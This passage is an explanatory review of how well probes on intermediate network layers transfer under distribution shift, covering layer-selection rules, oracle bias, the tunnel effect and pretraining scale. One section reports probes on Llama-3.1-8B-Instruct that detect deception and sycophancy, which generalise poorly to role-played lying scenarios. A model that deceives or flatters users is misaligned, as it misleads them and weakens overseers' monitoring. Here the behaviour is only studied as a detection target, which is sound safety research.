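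A probe on an earlier layer can also memorise training examples more easily. In simulations by Holstege and colleagues, a standard linear probe used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the exceptions with irrelevant noise features. This became easier as the number of noise features grew. In the Waterbirds networks, which had 4,795 training images, the flattened output of layer 7 has 100,352 numbers per image, compared with 2,048 at layer 8. A penalty on large weights limits this kind of memorisation, and layer 7 still did better than layer 8, so memorisation cannot have been the dominant effect there.

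### Training the probes on unseen ID data

One experiment could separate the two explanations. Before training the network, researchers would set aside part of the training data with the same skewed mix of groups. For each layer, they would then train one probe on images the network had seen and another on the same number of unseen images, and compare the probes on shifted data. If memorisation causes the last layer's weakness, training the probes on unseen images should remove most of the earlier layer's advantage, but if the last layer's features are inherently less stable, the advantage should remain.

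CelebA would suit this test better than Waterbirds. If 20% of the training data were set aside, that held-out portion would include about 277 blond men in CelebA but only 11 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds.

No study appears to have run this experiment at intermediate layers. Hill and colleagues come closest. They found that equally skewed unseen data brought no gain for ResNets or a vision transformer, but they tested only the last layer. Their comparison also doesn't quite fit this question, because the ordinary network had trained on all the data, including the part held out for retraining.

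Nguyen and colleagues also gave the minority groups extra weight, which may explain why their result seems to contradict this one. Together, the two results suggest that unseen minority examples help a lot when they have enough influence on the probe, but very little when the majority outnumbers them 20 to 1. This agrees with the two-cue example, in which the best classifier for skewed data follows the spurious cue even if nothing has been memorised.

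It also suggests that memorisation does not fully explain the gain on CelebA. An earlier layer did far better than the last one with skewed images that the network had already seen. If memorisation were the last layer's only problem, using unseen images with the same skew should have improved the last layer's results by a similar amount, but it did not. The comparison is rough because the two groups of researchers used different networks and Uselis and Oh chose the layer and settings using shifted data. Still, gender may also be harder to read than hair colour at an earlier layer, or have less effect on the probe there.

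Training the last layer on unseen, balanced images removed nearly all of the earlier layer's advantage on Waterbirds and CelebA. This is consistent with the memorisation explanation, but the images were both new to the network and balanced, so either change could be responsible.

The evidence against memorisation as the explanation is stronger for noise. In the few-shot experiment on CIFAR-10-C, the probes were trained on corrupted versions of images the network had never seen, and there were no minority groups to balance. The best earlier layer of the ResNet still clearly beat the last layer. Memorised training images cannot explain that gap, although they may widen it when probes are trained on the network's own training data.

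## Whether the layer can be chosen without shifted data

An earlier layer is useful in practice only if someone can tell which one to use. In their zero-shot experiments, Uselis and Oh trained the probes on in-distribution (ID) data but used labelled shifted, or out-of-distribution (OOD), data to choose the layer. They list as a contribution that earlier layers transfer better "even when no OOD supervision is available". The probe's weights were trained without OOD supervision, but the layer was chosen using OOD labels.

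### Why ID accuracy is a poor guide

In the image classifiers that Uselis and Oh tested, choosing the layer with the highest accuracy on held-out ID data usually selects the last layer, because ID accuracy tends to rise with depth. On Colored MNIST, this rule would select the last layer in both networks and miss the 7-point gain from an earlier layer.

Another option is to find the best layer on one dataset and reuse it on others. Uselis and Oh tested this by training probes on corrupted images from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, using a ResNet-18 for each. For the same type of corruption, the best layer often differed between the two datasets. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent.

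| Layer | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 74.6 | 30.4 |
| 6 | 75.7 | 42.7 |
| 7 | 70.8 | 45.0 |
| 8 (last) | 70.3 | 44.0 |

A probe on layer 6 scores 5.4 points higher than one on the last layer on CIFAR-10-C, but 1.3 points lower on CIFAR-100-C. These probes were trained on the shifted data, so their scores show where the information is easiest to read, but not which layer works best for a probe trained only on in-distribution data. The best layer for that kind of probe also seems to vary by dataset, since layer 7 is close to the best on Waterbirds and layer 5 is close to the best on CelebA.

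### The dispute over shifted validation data

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) studies domain generalisation, where a network learns from several sources of data and then faces a new one. It argues that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and that choosing them is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the weights, since any weight could be treated as a setting. The choice requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data, and finding a good assumption is the central difficulty of the field.

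They describe three rules:

- **Training-domain validation** holds out part of each training source and picks the model with the best accuracy on the held-out parts. It assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** leaves out each source in turn, trains on the others and measures accuracy on the missing one. It assumes that the new source comes from the same wider population of sources.
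- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, picks the model that does best on held-out data from the test source.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark methods. They ask researchers who use it to say so and to limit their access to the test source. They limit themselves to 20 combinations of settings per method.

The choice of selection rule can determine whether a method appears to work. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced Colored MNIST to show its method's advantage over ordinary training. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that most of the gains on that dataset disappear when the test environment is not used for selection. In the published version of their study, they compared fourteen methods on seven benchmarks, and none beat ordinary training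 by more than one point under the same conditions.

Uselis and Oh defend their protocol by saying that researchers in this field commonly use a few shifted examples to make design choices. This is true, but Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, whose paper is among those they cite for the practice, accept it only with these restrictions. Uselis and Oh also choose the last-layer probe's settings on shifted data, which avoids the unfair comparison that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz warn about, where only one of the two methods has access to the test source. But for a ResNet, they still make up to seven times as many attempts with the earlier layers as with the last layer.

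The method has a rule for choosing the layer, so it isn't incomplete in this sense. But the rule needs labelled shifted data, so the defence supports the comparison between layers better than it supports the claim that in-distribution data are enough.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation would avoid this problem, but it needs several labelled sources, and Waterbirds has only one training source. As a compromise, the clinical study reserves a separate environment for choosing the model. In some experiments, the spurious correlation in that environment falls between those in the training and test environments. A researcher could choose a probe's layer in the same way, using an existing shifted dataset. This would not be strict zero-shot transfer, and the CIFAR results suggest that the chosen layer might not suit the next dataset.

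### How much the best of seven scores exaggerates

Oracle selection also inflates the score. Suppose all eight layers of a network have a true accuracy of 50% on some shifted source. On a test set of n images, each measured accuracy differs from 50% by chance, with a standard deviation of 50/√n percentage points. The last layer gets a single score. The highest of seven independent scores is on average 1.35 standard deviations above the truth. The best earlier layer therefore appears to win by about

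1.35 × 50/√n points

even though no layer is better than any other.

In practice the errors are correlated, because an image that is hard for one layer's probe tends to be hard for the others. If the errors of any two probes have correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. Two probes with 50% accuracy that are both right or both wrong on 90% of the images have ρ = 0.8, which cuts the bias by more than half.

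The table applies this to the four ImageNet variants, where Uselis and Oh used oracle selection. The last three columns are in percentage points.

| Test set | Images in the standard set | Bias if errors are independent | Bias if ρ = 0.8 | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Cue-conflict | 1,280 | 1.89 | 0.85 | about 2 |
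| Silhouettes | 160 | 5.34 | 2.39 | about 2 |

Chance alone could produce the whole gain on ImageNet-R if errors are independent, and about half of it if they are correlated. The gain on the silhouettes looks much larger, but that test set is so small that the bias from picking the best layer could match it even if errors are strongly correlated. Averaging over several networks doesn't remove this bias if the best layer is picked separately for each one.

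These figures are probably too high, because the earliest layers are usually much worse than the rest and are unlikely to score highest. If only two layers have a realistic chance of scoring highest, the factor of 1.35 falls to 0.56. Choosing among the last layer's nine settings also raises its score somewhat.

This bias does not affect the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where a separate validation set decided the layer.

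### Always using the same position

The simplest alternative is to fix the layer in advance, for example at the one just before the last-layer features (layer 7 in Uselis and Oh's ResNets). On Waterbirds, always using that layer with ID-trained probes would give 86.7%, against 79.4% for the last layer. This is 7.3 of the 7.7 points that the best earlier layer gains.

The rule helps less with noise. With the probes trained on target data in the CIFAR table, it adds 0.5 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-100-C. In a vision transformer, it helps on CIFAR-10-C but not on CIFAR-100-C. The Waterbirds result may also be a reason only to skip a ResNet's final averaging step, not to go one layer back in general.

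This rule can be applied to a new dataset without shifted data. However, the Waterbirds result is not a strict zero-shot test, because Uselis and Oh chose the learning rate and penalty using shifted data. They also noticed the pattern in the test scores, so those scores cannot confirm it. A proper test would use new datasets, with the layer fixed beforehand and the learning rate and penalty chosen on ID data.

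Odonnat and colleagues propose probing large pretrained transformers at fixed positions. Each transformer block includes a feedforward step, which in a standard block widens the vector, applies a non-linear function and narrows the result. For vision models, they probe the widened vector in the final block, just after the non-linear function. For language models, they probe the output of the second normalisation step, just before the feedforward step, in the block 60% of the way through the network. The baseline in both cases is the output of the final block.

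The vision rule beat the baseline in 63.7% of 270 model-dataset pairs. On average it recovered 42% of the gain from the best location. The language rule did better, recovering 86% of the best gain. It helped all nine models, by an average of 2.4 points over 24 text classification tasks.

Only the language rule uses an earlier block, and depth accounts for a small part of its success. Probing the ordinary block output at 60% depth raised accuracy by about 0.5 points on average and lowered it for one model. The vision rule stays in the final block, so its success doesn't support probing an earlier one.

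The probes behind the 42% and 86% were trained on labelled examples from each dataset they were tested on, so these results are not zero-shot either. Odonnat and colleagues also derived the rules from the same results. They chose the widened vector because it was most often the best location in vision models, and 60% because it was the average best depth in the language models. The rules could recover smaller shares on new models and datasets.

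The vision rule looks weakest on corrupted images. Odonnat and colleagues give separate results for four models with 307 million parameters, on datasets that include three heavily corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and corrupted version, the rule adds only 0.2 points, while the best location adds 1.55. For probes trained on clean images, the best depth also depends on how severe the corruption is, so no fixed depth is always best.

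### Choosing a layer from its geometry

Some rules for choosing a layer use each layer's representations but no labels. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules on probes that predict whether a language model's answer or summary is correct. The paper's own rule uses intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's representations vary.

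To estimate it, they find the distances r₁ and r₂ from each representation to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the representations fill d dimensions evenly, the median of r₂/r₁ is 2^(1/d). That is 2 in one dimension and about 1.07 in ten, so ratios closer to 1 indicate a higher dimension. The rule then works as follows:

1. Estimate the intrinsic dimension at every layer.
2. Go through the peaks from the earliest layer to the latest.
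3. Reject a peak if the dimension then climbs steadily to a higher value within a fixed number of layers, seven in the main experiments.
4. Use the first peak that survives.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the first lasting peak reflects the meaning of the text, while a later, often higher peak reflects wording details that the model needs to predict the next word. They tested the rule on two instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using small non-linear probes. The table gives the average AUROC on five question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets.

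| Rule for choosing the layer | Llama, questions | Mistral, questions | Llama, summaries | Mistral, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lasting peak in dimension | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Highest dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |

The third rule is validation on held-out ID data, which requires labels and a trained probe at every layer. The first lasting peak matches it on questions and beats it on summaries. Finding the peak takes about 10 seconds for all 32 layers of the Llama model, while validation takes about 30.

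The rule meets the strict zero-shot standard, since it needs only ID inputs. But each probe was trained and tested on different parts of the same dataset, so the experiment involved no shift. It shows that the rule can find a good layer for ID data, but doesn't test whether it can find one for shifted data.

Label-free rules are also limited in what they can do about spurious cues. The training images of Colored MNIST and its reversed version have the same mix of shapes and colours, and only the labels differ. A label-free rule applied to a frozen pretrained network will therefore choose the same layer for both datasets, even if shape is easier to read at one layer and colour at another.

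### Cross-validation on the training data

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, chose their layers by cross-validation. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) and high-stakes situations. For each of these, they divided the training data into five parts, keeping matched examples together. At every layer, they fitted a simple probe to four parts and measured its AUROC on the fifth, repeating this until they had tested on every part. The simple probe's direction runs from the average representation of the negative examples to that of the positive ones. They then used the earliest layer with the highest average AUROC.

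Choosing the layer by validation on in-distribution data gave layer 12 of 32 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high-stakes situations. None of these is the last layer, probably because a language model is trained to predict the next word, not to detect deception. Its last layer therefore has no built-in advantage on the probe's task, unlike an image classifier's.

The rule is strict because no shifted data influenced the choice of layer. Bajwa and Poesio then tested five types of probe at the chosen layers. For deception, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.992 on a shifted test set built much like the training data, but only 0.706 on role-played scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. The best AUROCs were 0.774 for high-stakes situations in real conversations and 0.879 for sycophancy about arithmetic. The best type of probe varied between test sets, so quoting only these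 scores reintroduces a little oracle selection.

The deception result also shows that ID data may be of little help in choosing a layer. The cross-validated AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000. Taking the earlier of the two is a convention and gives no evidence about which transfers best. Bajwa and Poesio tested the probes on shifted data only at the chosen layers, so the drop to 0.706 could reflect a poor choice of layer or a shift that would make a probe fail at any layer.

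### Comparing an ID-chosen layer with the last one

Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection*, most directly test whether the layer can be chosen without shifted data. They trained a linear probe at every layer of five language models to detect false answers, using two general question sets and three narrower ones about cities, athletes' birth dates and film casts. Training on one set and testing on another gave 20 shifted pairs.

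They compared the last-layer probe with using the layer that has the best accuracy on held-out ID data, using the most confident layer for each answer, and taking a majority vote of all layers. They also built CLAP, which avoids choosing a layer. It compresses each layer's representation to 128 numbers and feeds the resulting sequence into a small transformer, which learns how much attention to give each layer. CLAP's weights and settings also come from ID data, so all of these methods are strict zero-shot.

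Suresh and colleagues report CLAP's percentage gain in AUROC over each alternative. Dividing these gains by one another gives each method's approximate percentage advantage over the last layer.

| Language model | Best layer on ID data | Most confident layer | Majority vote | CLAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 2.7 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Alpaca 7B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.9 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.8 | 7.0 | −0.1 | 5.1 |
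| Gemma 2B | 2.6 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | 4.7 | −3.3 | 2.4 |

The layer chosen on in-distribution data beat the last layer in four of the five models. This is evidence for the first view under the strict protocol, since no shifted labels were used. CLAP beat the last layer in all five models, but picking the most confident layer worked better than CLAP in two of them.

The advantages are small, though, and the starting point is low. For Llama 7B, Suresh and colleagues give CLAP's actual AUROC on two of the shifted pairs. The version trained on TriviaQA scored 0.820 on new TriviaQA questions but 0.574 on questions about cities. For the version trained on Natural Questions, the other general set, AUROC fell from 0.866 to 0.558. From scores this low, a 4% gain adds only about 0.02, which leaves the detector not much better than guessing.

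CLAP is also far more flexible than a linear probe. It has 1.1 million weights, while a probe on one layer of Llama 7B has about 4,000. A simpler method of similar size, which compresses all the layers and joins them into one vector, scored 0.568 and 0.544 on the same two pairs. These scores are within about one standard deviation of CLAP's, so most of CLAP's benefit may come from using many layers at once, not from its attention mechanism.

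## Whether the advantage depends on how the network was trained

In Uselis and Oh's experiments, moving a probe to an earlier layer added 26 points on CelebA, where the network had learned to separate two classes of hair colour. It added only 0.34 points on ImageNet-R, where the networks had learned 1,000 classes of photograph. The advantage may therefore come from training a network on a narrow dataset rather than from the probe's depth. If so, it should shrink in networks trained on more varied data.

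Most research on this possibility concerns a different kind of shift. A probe depends on two sets of training data, the network's and its own, and new data can differ from either. Suppose someone takes a network trained only on animals, trains a probe on photographs of flowers, and tests the probe on more flowers from the same source. The flowers are shifted data for the network but not for the probe. Such a target-trained probe can show only whether a layer has kept information that the network's own task did not require.

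### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, trained VGGs, ResNets and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, which consist only of fully connected layers) on small images and fitted a probe to every layer. In all three types of network, the probes' accuracy on ID data rose over the early layers and levelled off before the final layer. Masarczyk and colleagues call the early part the extractor and the rest the tunnel, and they define the tunnel as starting where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

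The table gives that layer for three training sets. CINIC-10 has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but many more images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, 13 layers | 4 | – | – |
| VGG, 19 layers | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet, 34 layers | 20 | 17 | 29 |

In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the last 12 layers therefore contribute no more than 5% of the final accuracy, but they still change the representations a great deal. Masarczyk and colleagues measured this change with the numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the representations vary noticeably. To compute it, they counted the singular values of each layer's covariance matrix that were above one-thousandth of the largest. In the MLP and the VGG, the rank fell through the tunnel to about ten, the number of classes, which resembles neural collapse. In the ResNet, it stayed higher and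 jumped briefly near the end.

A low rank limits what a new probe can do. If the representations vary in only ten directions, the probe can use only those ten, and images that differ in other ways get the same score. But the rank leaves out every direction with less than one-thousandth of the largest variance, so some of the information that seems lost may still be present and only harder for a probe to use. Values along a direction just below that cut-off have a spread about 32 times narrower than along the strongest direction. A probe could still use that direction with weights about 32 times as large, although a penalty on large weights would discourage this.

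To see how the tunnel affects new data, Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted and tested probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked just before the tunnel and fell inside it, along with the rank. These probes were target-trained, and the best layer was chosen by test score. This experiment could not be done zero-shot, because a probe trained on CIFAR-10 can only predict CIFAR-10's classes, and CIFAR-100 has different ones.

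Masarczyk and colleagues recommend using features from the tunnel's entrance when the data shift. This rule is useful because finding the entrance requires only labelled ID data, but it does not always work. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a 17-layer VGG on small images. ID accuracy reached 95% of its final value at layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets had already started to fall at layer 9.

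The length of the tunnel was also an early sign that narrow training matters. When Masarczyk and colleagues made the MLP deeper, the extractor still ended at about the same layer, so the extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. Training on more classes shortened it, most clearly in the ResNet, where the tunnel's start moved from layer 20 with CIFAR-10 to layer 29 with CIFAR-100. A network seems to use as many layers as its task requires and compress the result in the rest.

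### More classes, a weaker tunnel

Harun and colleagues suspected that the tunnel effect was largely a product of small images and few classes. They trained 64 networks, using eight architectures from the VGG, ResNet and vision transformer families. They trained 52 of the networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, eight on CIFAR-100 and four on CIFAR-10. They then fitted 8,604 linear probes, covering every layer of each network on the ID data and on eight other datasets, which included ImageNet-R and datasets of flowers, birds and aircraft. The probes for the other datasets were again target-trained.

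Their main measure is the percentage of performance retained,

r = 100 × a_p / a_m

where a_p is the accuracy of the probe on the last-layer features and a_m is the accuracy at the best layer. If the best layer scores 50% and the last one 40%, the network retains 80%. Harun and colleagues chose the best layer by oracle selection, which makes the tunnel look slightly stronger than it is.

Harun and colleagues call a tunnel strong if r is below 80%, medium from 80% to 90%, weak from 90% to 95%, and negligible above that. Averaged over the eight datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel, 13 a medium one, eight a weak one and four a negligible one. These proportions are a poor guide to networks in general, because the researchers deliberately varied the training conditions and included many unfavourable ones.

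Comparisons between matched networks are more informative. The table gives the average percentage retained.

| Comparison | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-100, as training data | 35.8 | 73.4 |
| Without, then with, random crops and flips | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| VGG with 17 layers, then 11 | 69.4 | 89.2 |
| VGG that shrinks small images in its first two stages, then one that does not | 64.9 | 84.4 |

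The number of classes had the largest effect. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, so dataset size cannot explain the difference. Harun and colleagues also divided 10,000 ImageNet-100 images among 10, 50 or 100 classes. More classes greatly weakened the tunnel, while adding images to a fixed set of 100 classes had a relatively small effect. This fits the earlier finding about rank. If the late layers keep about as many directions as there are classes, a network trained on more classes will keep more of the differences between images that a new task might need.

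Cropping and flipping the training images, a form of data augmentation, also helped. Higher resolution helped on average, but its effect depended on the network. Without augmentation, increasing the image size from 32 to 224 pixels raised the percentage retained from 41.3% to 80.8% in a ResNet-18 but lowered it from 95.3% to 63.6% in a small vision transformer.

The transformer retained a smaller percentage with larger images because its best layer improved, not because its last layer got worse. The last layer's average accuracy on the other datasets was 32% at both resolutions. Dividing that accuracy by the share retained at each resolution shows that the best layer improved from about 34% to about 47%, so the larger images gave the middle of the network better features. The percentage retained can therefore be low because the middle of a network is unusually good, or high because every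 layer is equally poor.

Harun and colleagues revised the tunnel hypothesis to account for these results. In their version, the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data, and there is no tunnel if the data are diverse enough.

Harun and colleagues also disagree with Masarczyk and colleagues about what the late layers, or "tunnel", do. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, and saved the tunnel after each task. Putting the second task's tunnel on the first task's extractor changed accuracy on the first task only slightly, from 92.0% to 92.5%. Harun and colleagues repeated the test with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes. Swapping the tunnels lowered accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images, and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones.

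This matters for the common explanation that late layers transfer badly because they specialise in the training data. In the five-class networks, the late layers compressed the data but were interchangeable between tasks, so they had hardly specialised in particular classes, whereas the late layers of the 50-class networks had. The two experiments also used different architectures, so it is unclear whether the architecture or the number of classes caused the difference.

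### Networks trained on all of ImageNet

Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used networks that other groups had trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Six, four vision transformers and two ConvNeXts (a more recent convolutional design), retained between 95.4% and 99.7% of their best performance on average. The other two, both ResNet-50s, retained 82.0% and 86.2%. Harun and colleagues call the tunnels in these two networks weak, but they are medium by the paper's own cut-offs.

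All eight networks were trained on ImageNet, so the number of classes cannot explain why the ResNet-50s did worse. Architecture and the details of training must matter too. This matters for the earlier evidence because Uselis and Oh also used ResNet-50s for Waterbirds and CelebA.

Results also differ widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. The last layer of the ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet's labels retained 99.8% of the best layer's accuracy on STL-10, a set of ten everyday classes, but only 37.3% on a set of 100 types of aircraft. It identified 17% of the aircraft correctly, while the best layer identified about 46%. Telling similar aircraft apart probably requires details that are rarely needed to distinguish ImageNet's classes, so broad training preserves the last layer's accuracy only on tasks that resemble something in the training data.

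On ImageNet-R, where the classes come from ImageNet and only the style is new, the same network retained 92.0%, and the four transformers retained between 95.6% and 100%. An earlier layer therefore offered little advantage for most of these networks, even when the probes were trained on the restyled images. This is consistent with the small gain that Uselis and Oh found on ImageNet-R with ID-trained probes.

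### What the tunnel effect leaves unexplained

A tunnel does not seem to explain the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, even though each network learned only two classes, which should produce a strong one. A tunnel would also hurt target-trained probes, which did not happen on these datasets. Harun and colleagues' measure, applied to the worst-group accuracy of Uselis and Oh's probes trained on balanced held-out images, gives 99.9% on Waterbirds and 98.8% on CelebA, so any tunnel would count as negligible.

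Narrow training might still be part of why the ID-trained probes fail, for example by making the cue easier to read at the last layer, but the tunnel experiments do not test this. Harun and colleagues list biased datasets among the cases where nobody has studied the tunnel effect.

The explanation fits the noise results better. By the same measure, the ResNet-18s in Uselis and Oh's target-trained experiments retained 92.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 97.8% on CIFAR-100-C. The network that had learned more classes lost less at its last layer, as the revised hypothesis predicts. But two networks are too few to establish this, especially since their test sets also differed.

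### Before and after training on the new data

In March 2026, Odonnat and colleagues separated depth from training more directly by keeping the architecture and test images the same and changing only what the network had learned. They used a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes. For each of several datasets, they trained probes on the pretrained network, then again after fine-tuning the whole network on that dataset.

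With the pretrained network, the last layer did well on flowers, but on heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 images accuracy peaked at the middle layers and declined towards the end. After the network was fine-tuned on the same kind of images as the probe, the last layer was best on every dataset. This is good evidence that the middle layers' advantage depends on a mismatch between the network's training data and the new data, rather than on depth alone.

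It is less clear that the advantage grows with the size of the mismatch. Odonnat and colleagues had no direct measure of the shift, so they ranked the datasets by the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks. In a repeat of the experiment with three random seeds, published in November, this accuracy was 99.2% on flowers, 99.0% on clean CIFAR-10, 97.2% on images with altered contrast and 89.6% on images with speckle noise. But this ranking mixes a dataset's difficulty with its distance from the pretraining data. Noise destroys detail, so a noisy dataset would be hard even for a network trained only on noisy images.

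The experiment also tests each fine-tuned network on the kind of data it was fine-tuned on, so it does not show how well the network's last layer would work under another shift, which is what Waterbirds and CelebA test.

### Gains shrink as pretraining grows

The November study by Odonnat and colleagues extends the comparison to 18 datasets and 15 vision transformers from four families, again with probes trained on the target data. The ViT family was trained with supervision on ImageNet-21k. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images without labels, and AIMv2 was trained to generate image patches and text.

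The table shows how much each family gained from probing at the best location instead of at the output of the final block. Odonnat and colleagues considered every block and every step within a block, and chose the location by test score. The accuracies and gains are averages for the 307-million-parameter version. The last column is the share of errors that probing at the best location removed, averaged over all model sizes. The number of images seen includes repeats. Tokens are mostly the small patches into which a transformer divides an image.

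| Family | Images seen (billions) | Tokens seen (trillions) | Final block (%) | Gain (points) | Errors removed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 1.3 | 0.25 | 66.0 | 4.4 | 15.7 |
| DINOv2 | 1.9 | 1.75 | 78.0 | 2.4 | 12.1 |
| AIMv2 | 12.3 | 3.15 | 79.4 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| DINOv3 | 4.1 | 3.90 | 79.8 | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The gain falls steadily as the number of pretraining tokens rises. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining is more likely to have included images similar to the new ones. They call the pattern observational, since the families also differ in architecture, training method and data quality. The order would not hold if one counted images instead of tokens, because AIMv2 saw three times as many images as DINOv3 but gained more from the best location. Model size made no significant difference within any family.

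The best location also gained more on datasets where the final block made more errors, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Some of this is unavoidable, because when the final block already classifies 99.6% of flowers correctly, no other location can gain more than 0.4 points. Comparing families by the share of errors removed partly corrects for this, and it ranks them in the same order as the raw gain.

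Large-scale pretraining lowers the average gain but doesn't remove it for every kind of image. On Quickdraw, a set of simple line drawings, the best location in the 307-million-parameter models added 8.4 points for DINOv2 and about 7 for both DINOv3 and AIMv2, and the middle layers clearly beat the last one in every family. On images with severe speckle noise, the gain was 0.5 points for DINOv3 but 4.4 for AIMv2, a larger gain than the much less trained ViT had.

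Depth accounts for only part of these gains. On average, choosing the best block but still reading its ordinary output recovered 32% of the gain from the best location. The best location was in the final block more often than in any other.

### The one test with clean training images

Only one of Odonnat and colleagues' vision experiments tests whether a learned rule carries over to shifted data. In that experiment, probes were fitted to clean CIFAR-10 images, and worse corruption brought a larger oracle gain and an earlier best depth. None of the 15 networks had learned CIFAR-10's ten classes as its main task, so the effect does not require training on a small, narrow dataset.

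The growing gain has the same weakness as the correlation above, because severe corruption leaves more errors to remove. The change in depth doesn't have this problem.

Odonnat and colleagues averaged these results over all 15 networks, so the results don't show whether the gain of an ID-trained probe shrinks as pretraining grows. The fall from ViT to DINOv3 was measured with target-trained probes. A similar fall with ID-trained probes is reasonable to expect but uncertain, because the two kinds of probe can behave very differently, as they did on CelebA.

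### Does the training objective matter?

Two studies from 2025 reached different conclusions about which vision models benefit from intermediate layers. *Layer by Layer*, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues, found that middle layers beat the last one in language models. According to Odonnat and colleagues, the only vision models in which it found this were autoregressive ones, which learn by predicting the next part of an image from the earlier parts. The last layer remained best in ordinary vision transformers and in DINOv2. Skean and colleagues concluded that autoregressive training was responsible for the middle layers' advantage.

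Bolya, Huang and colleagues found in *Perception Encoder* that the best features of contrastive vision models were in intermediate layers. These models learn to give similar representations to matching inputs, such as an image and its caption. They are not autoregressive, so autoregressive training cannot be the only cause of the intermediate layers' advantage.

In their March paper, Odonnat and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the results. Skean and colleagues tested their vision models only on ImageNet, which was also in the models' pretraining data. When the network's data and the probe's data match, the last layer should perform best. On less familiar images, Odonnat and colleagues found that middle layers outperformed the last layer in a supervised transformer too.

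The November results also count against autoregression as the main factor. AIMv2 is autoregressive, yet it gained less than half as much from the best location as the supervised ViT did. An autoregressive objective therefore need not produce a large gain, and other objectives can. The training objective may still have some influence, because AIMv2 also had far more pretraining.

### Classes the network has never seen

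Gerritz, Dyballa and Zucker (2024), in *Zero-Shot Generalization Across Architectures for Visual Classification*, found that networks fine-tuned on the same data don't all have their best layer in much the same place, so the diversity of the training data can't be all that determines its position. They fine-tuned seven networks pretrained on ImageNet to recognise which of 15 calligraphers had written a Chinese character, then ran characters by five other calligraphers through the networks.

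Gerritz and colleagues used the k-means algorithm, not a probe, to sort the new characters into clusters at each layer, using only the characters' representations. They compared the clusters with the true calligraphers on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match), and used these true labels to find the best layer. "Zero-shot" in their title means that the clustering needed no labels. The test does not apply a rule learned on the original 15 calligraphers.

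All seven networks were at least 95% accurate on the calligraphers they were trained on, but their best scores for separating new ones ranged from 0.62 to 0.79. Swin, a type of vision transformer, scored 0.62 despite 98% accuracy, while PoolFormer, a related design without attention, scored 0.79 with 99% accuracy. In four of the networks, including the ResNet and the standard vision transformer, an intermediate layer separated the new calligraphers best.

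In a longer follow-up, *A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization*, Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker (2024) repeated the test on six networks with photographs as well as calligraphy. For the photographs, they fine-tuned the networks on 15 CIFAR-100 classes and held out five kinds of flower that are not among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The standard vision transformer separated the new classes best in its early layers, while Swin did so only in its final stage. Both were fine-tuned on the same data, so the difference must come from their architecture or their earlier training.

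Dyballa and colleagues also trained linear probes on 500 labelled images from the unseen classes and tested them on another 360. On the flowers, the standard transformer's best clustering score was only 0.26, but its best probe scored 0.90. For Swin, the figures were 0.04 and 0.67. The new classes did not form neat clusters, but a probe trained on labels could often separate them. The best layer was mostly the same by either method.

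For a given network, the best layer was usually the same for calligraphy as for photographs, but in Uselis and Oh's ResNet-18s it often changed between CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Researchers therefore may not be able to find a good layer once for each architecture and reuse it. The calligraphy test also differs from the corruption tests because separating five new calligraphers requires features that the old task did not use, whereas an ID-trained probe on corrupted images needs the old features to still indicate the same classes.

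## Probes on language models

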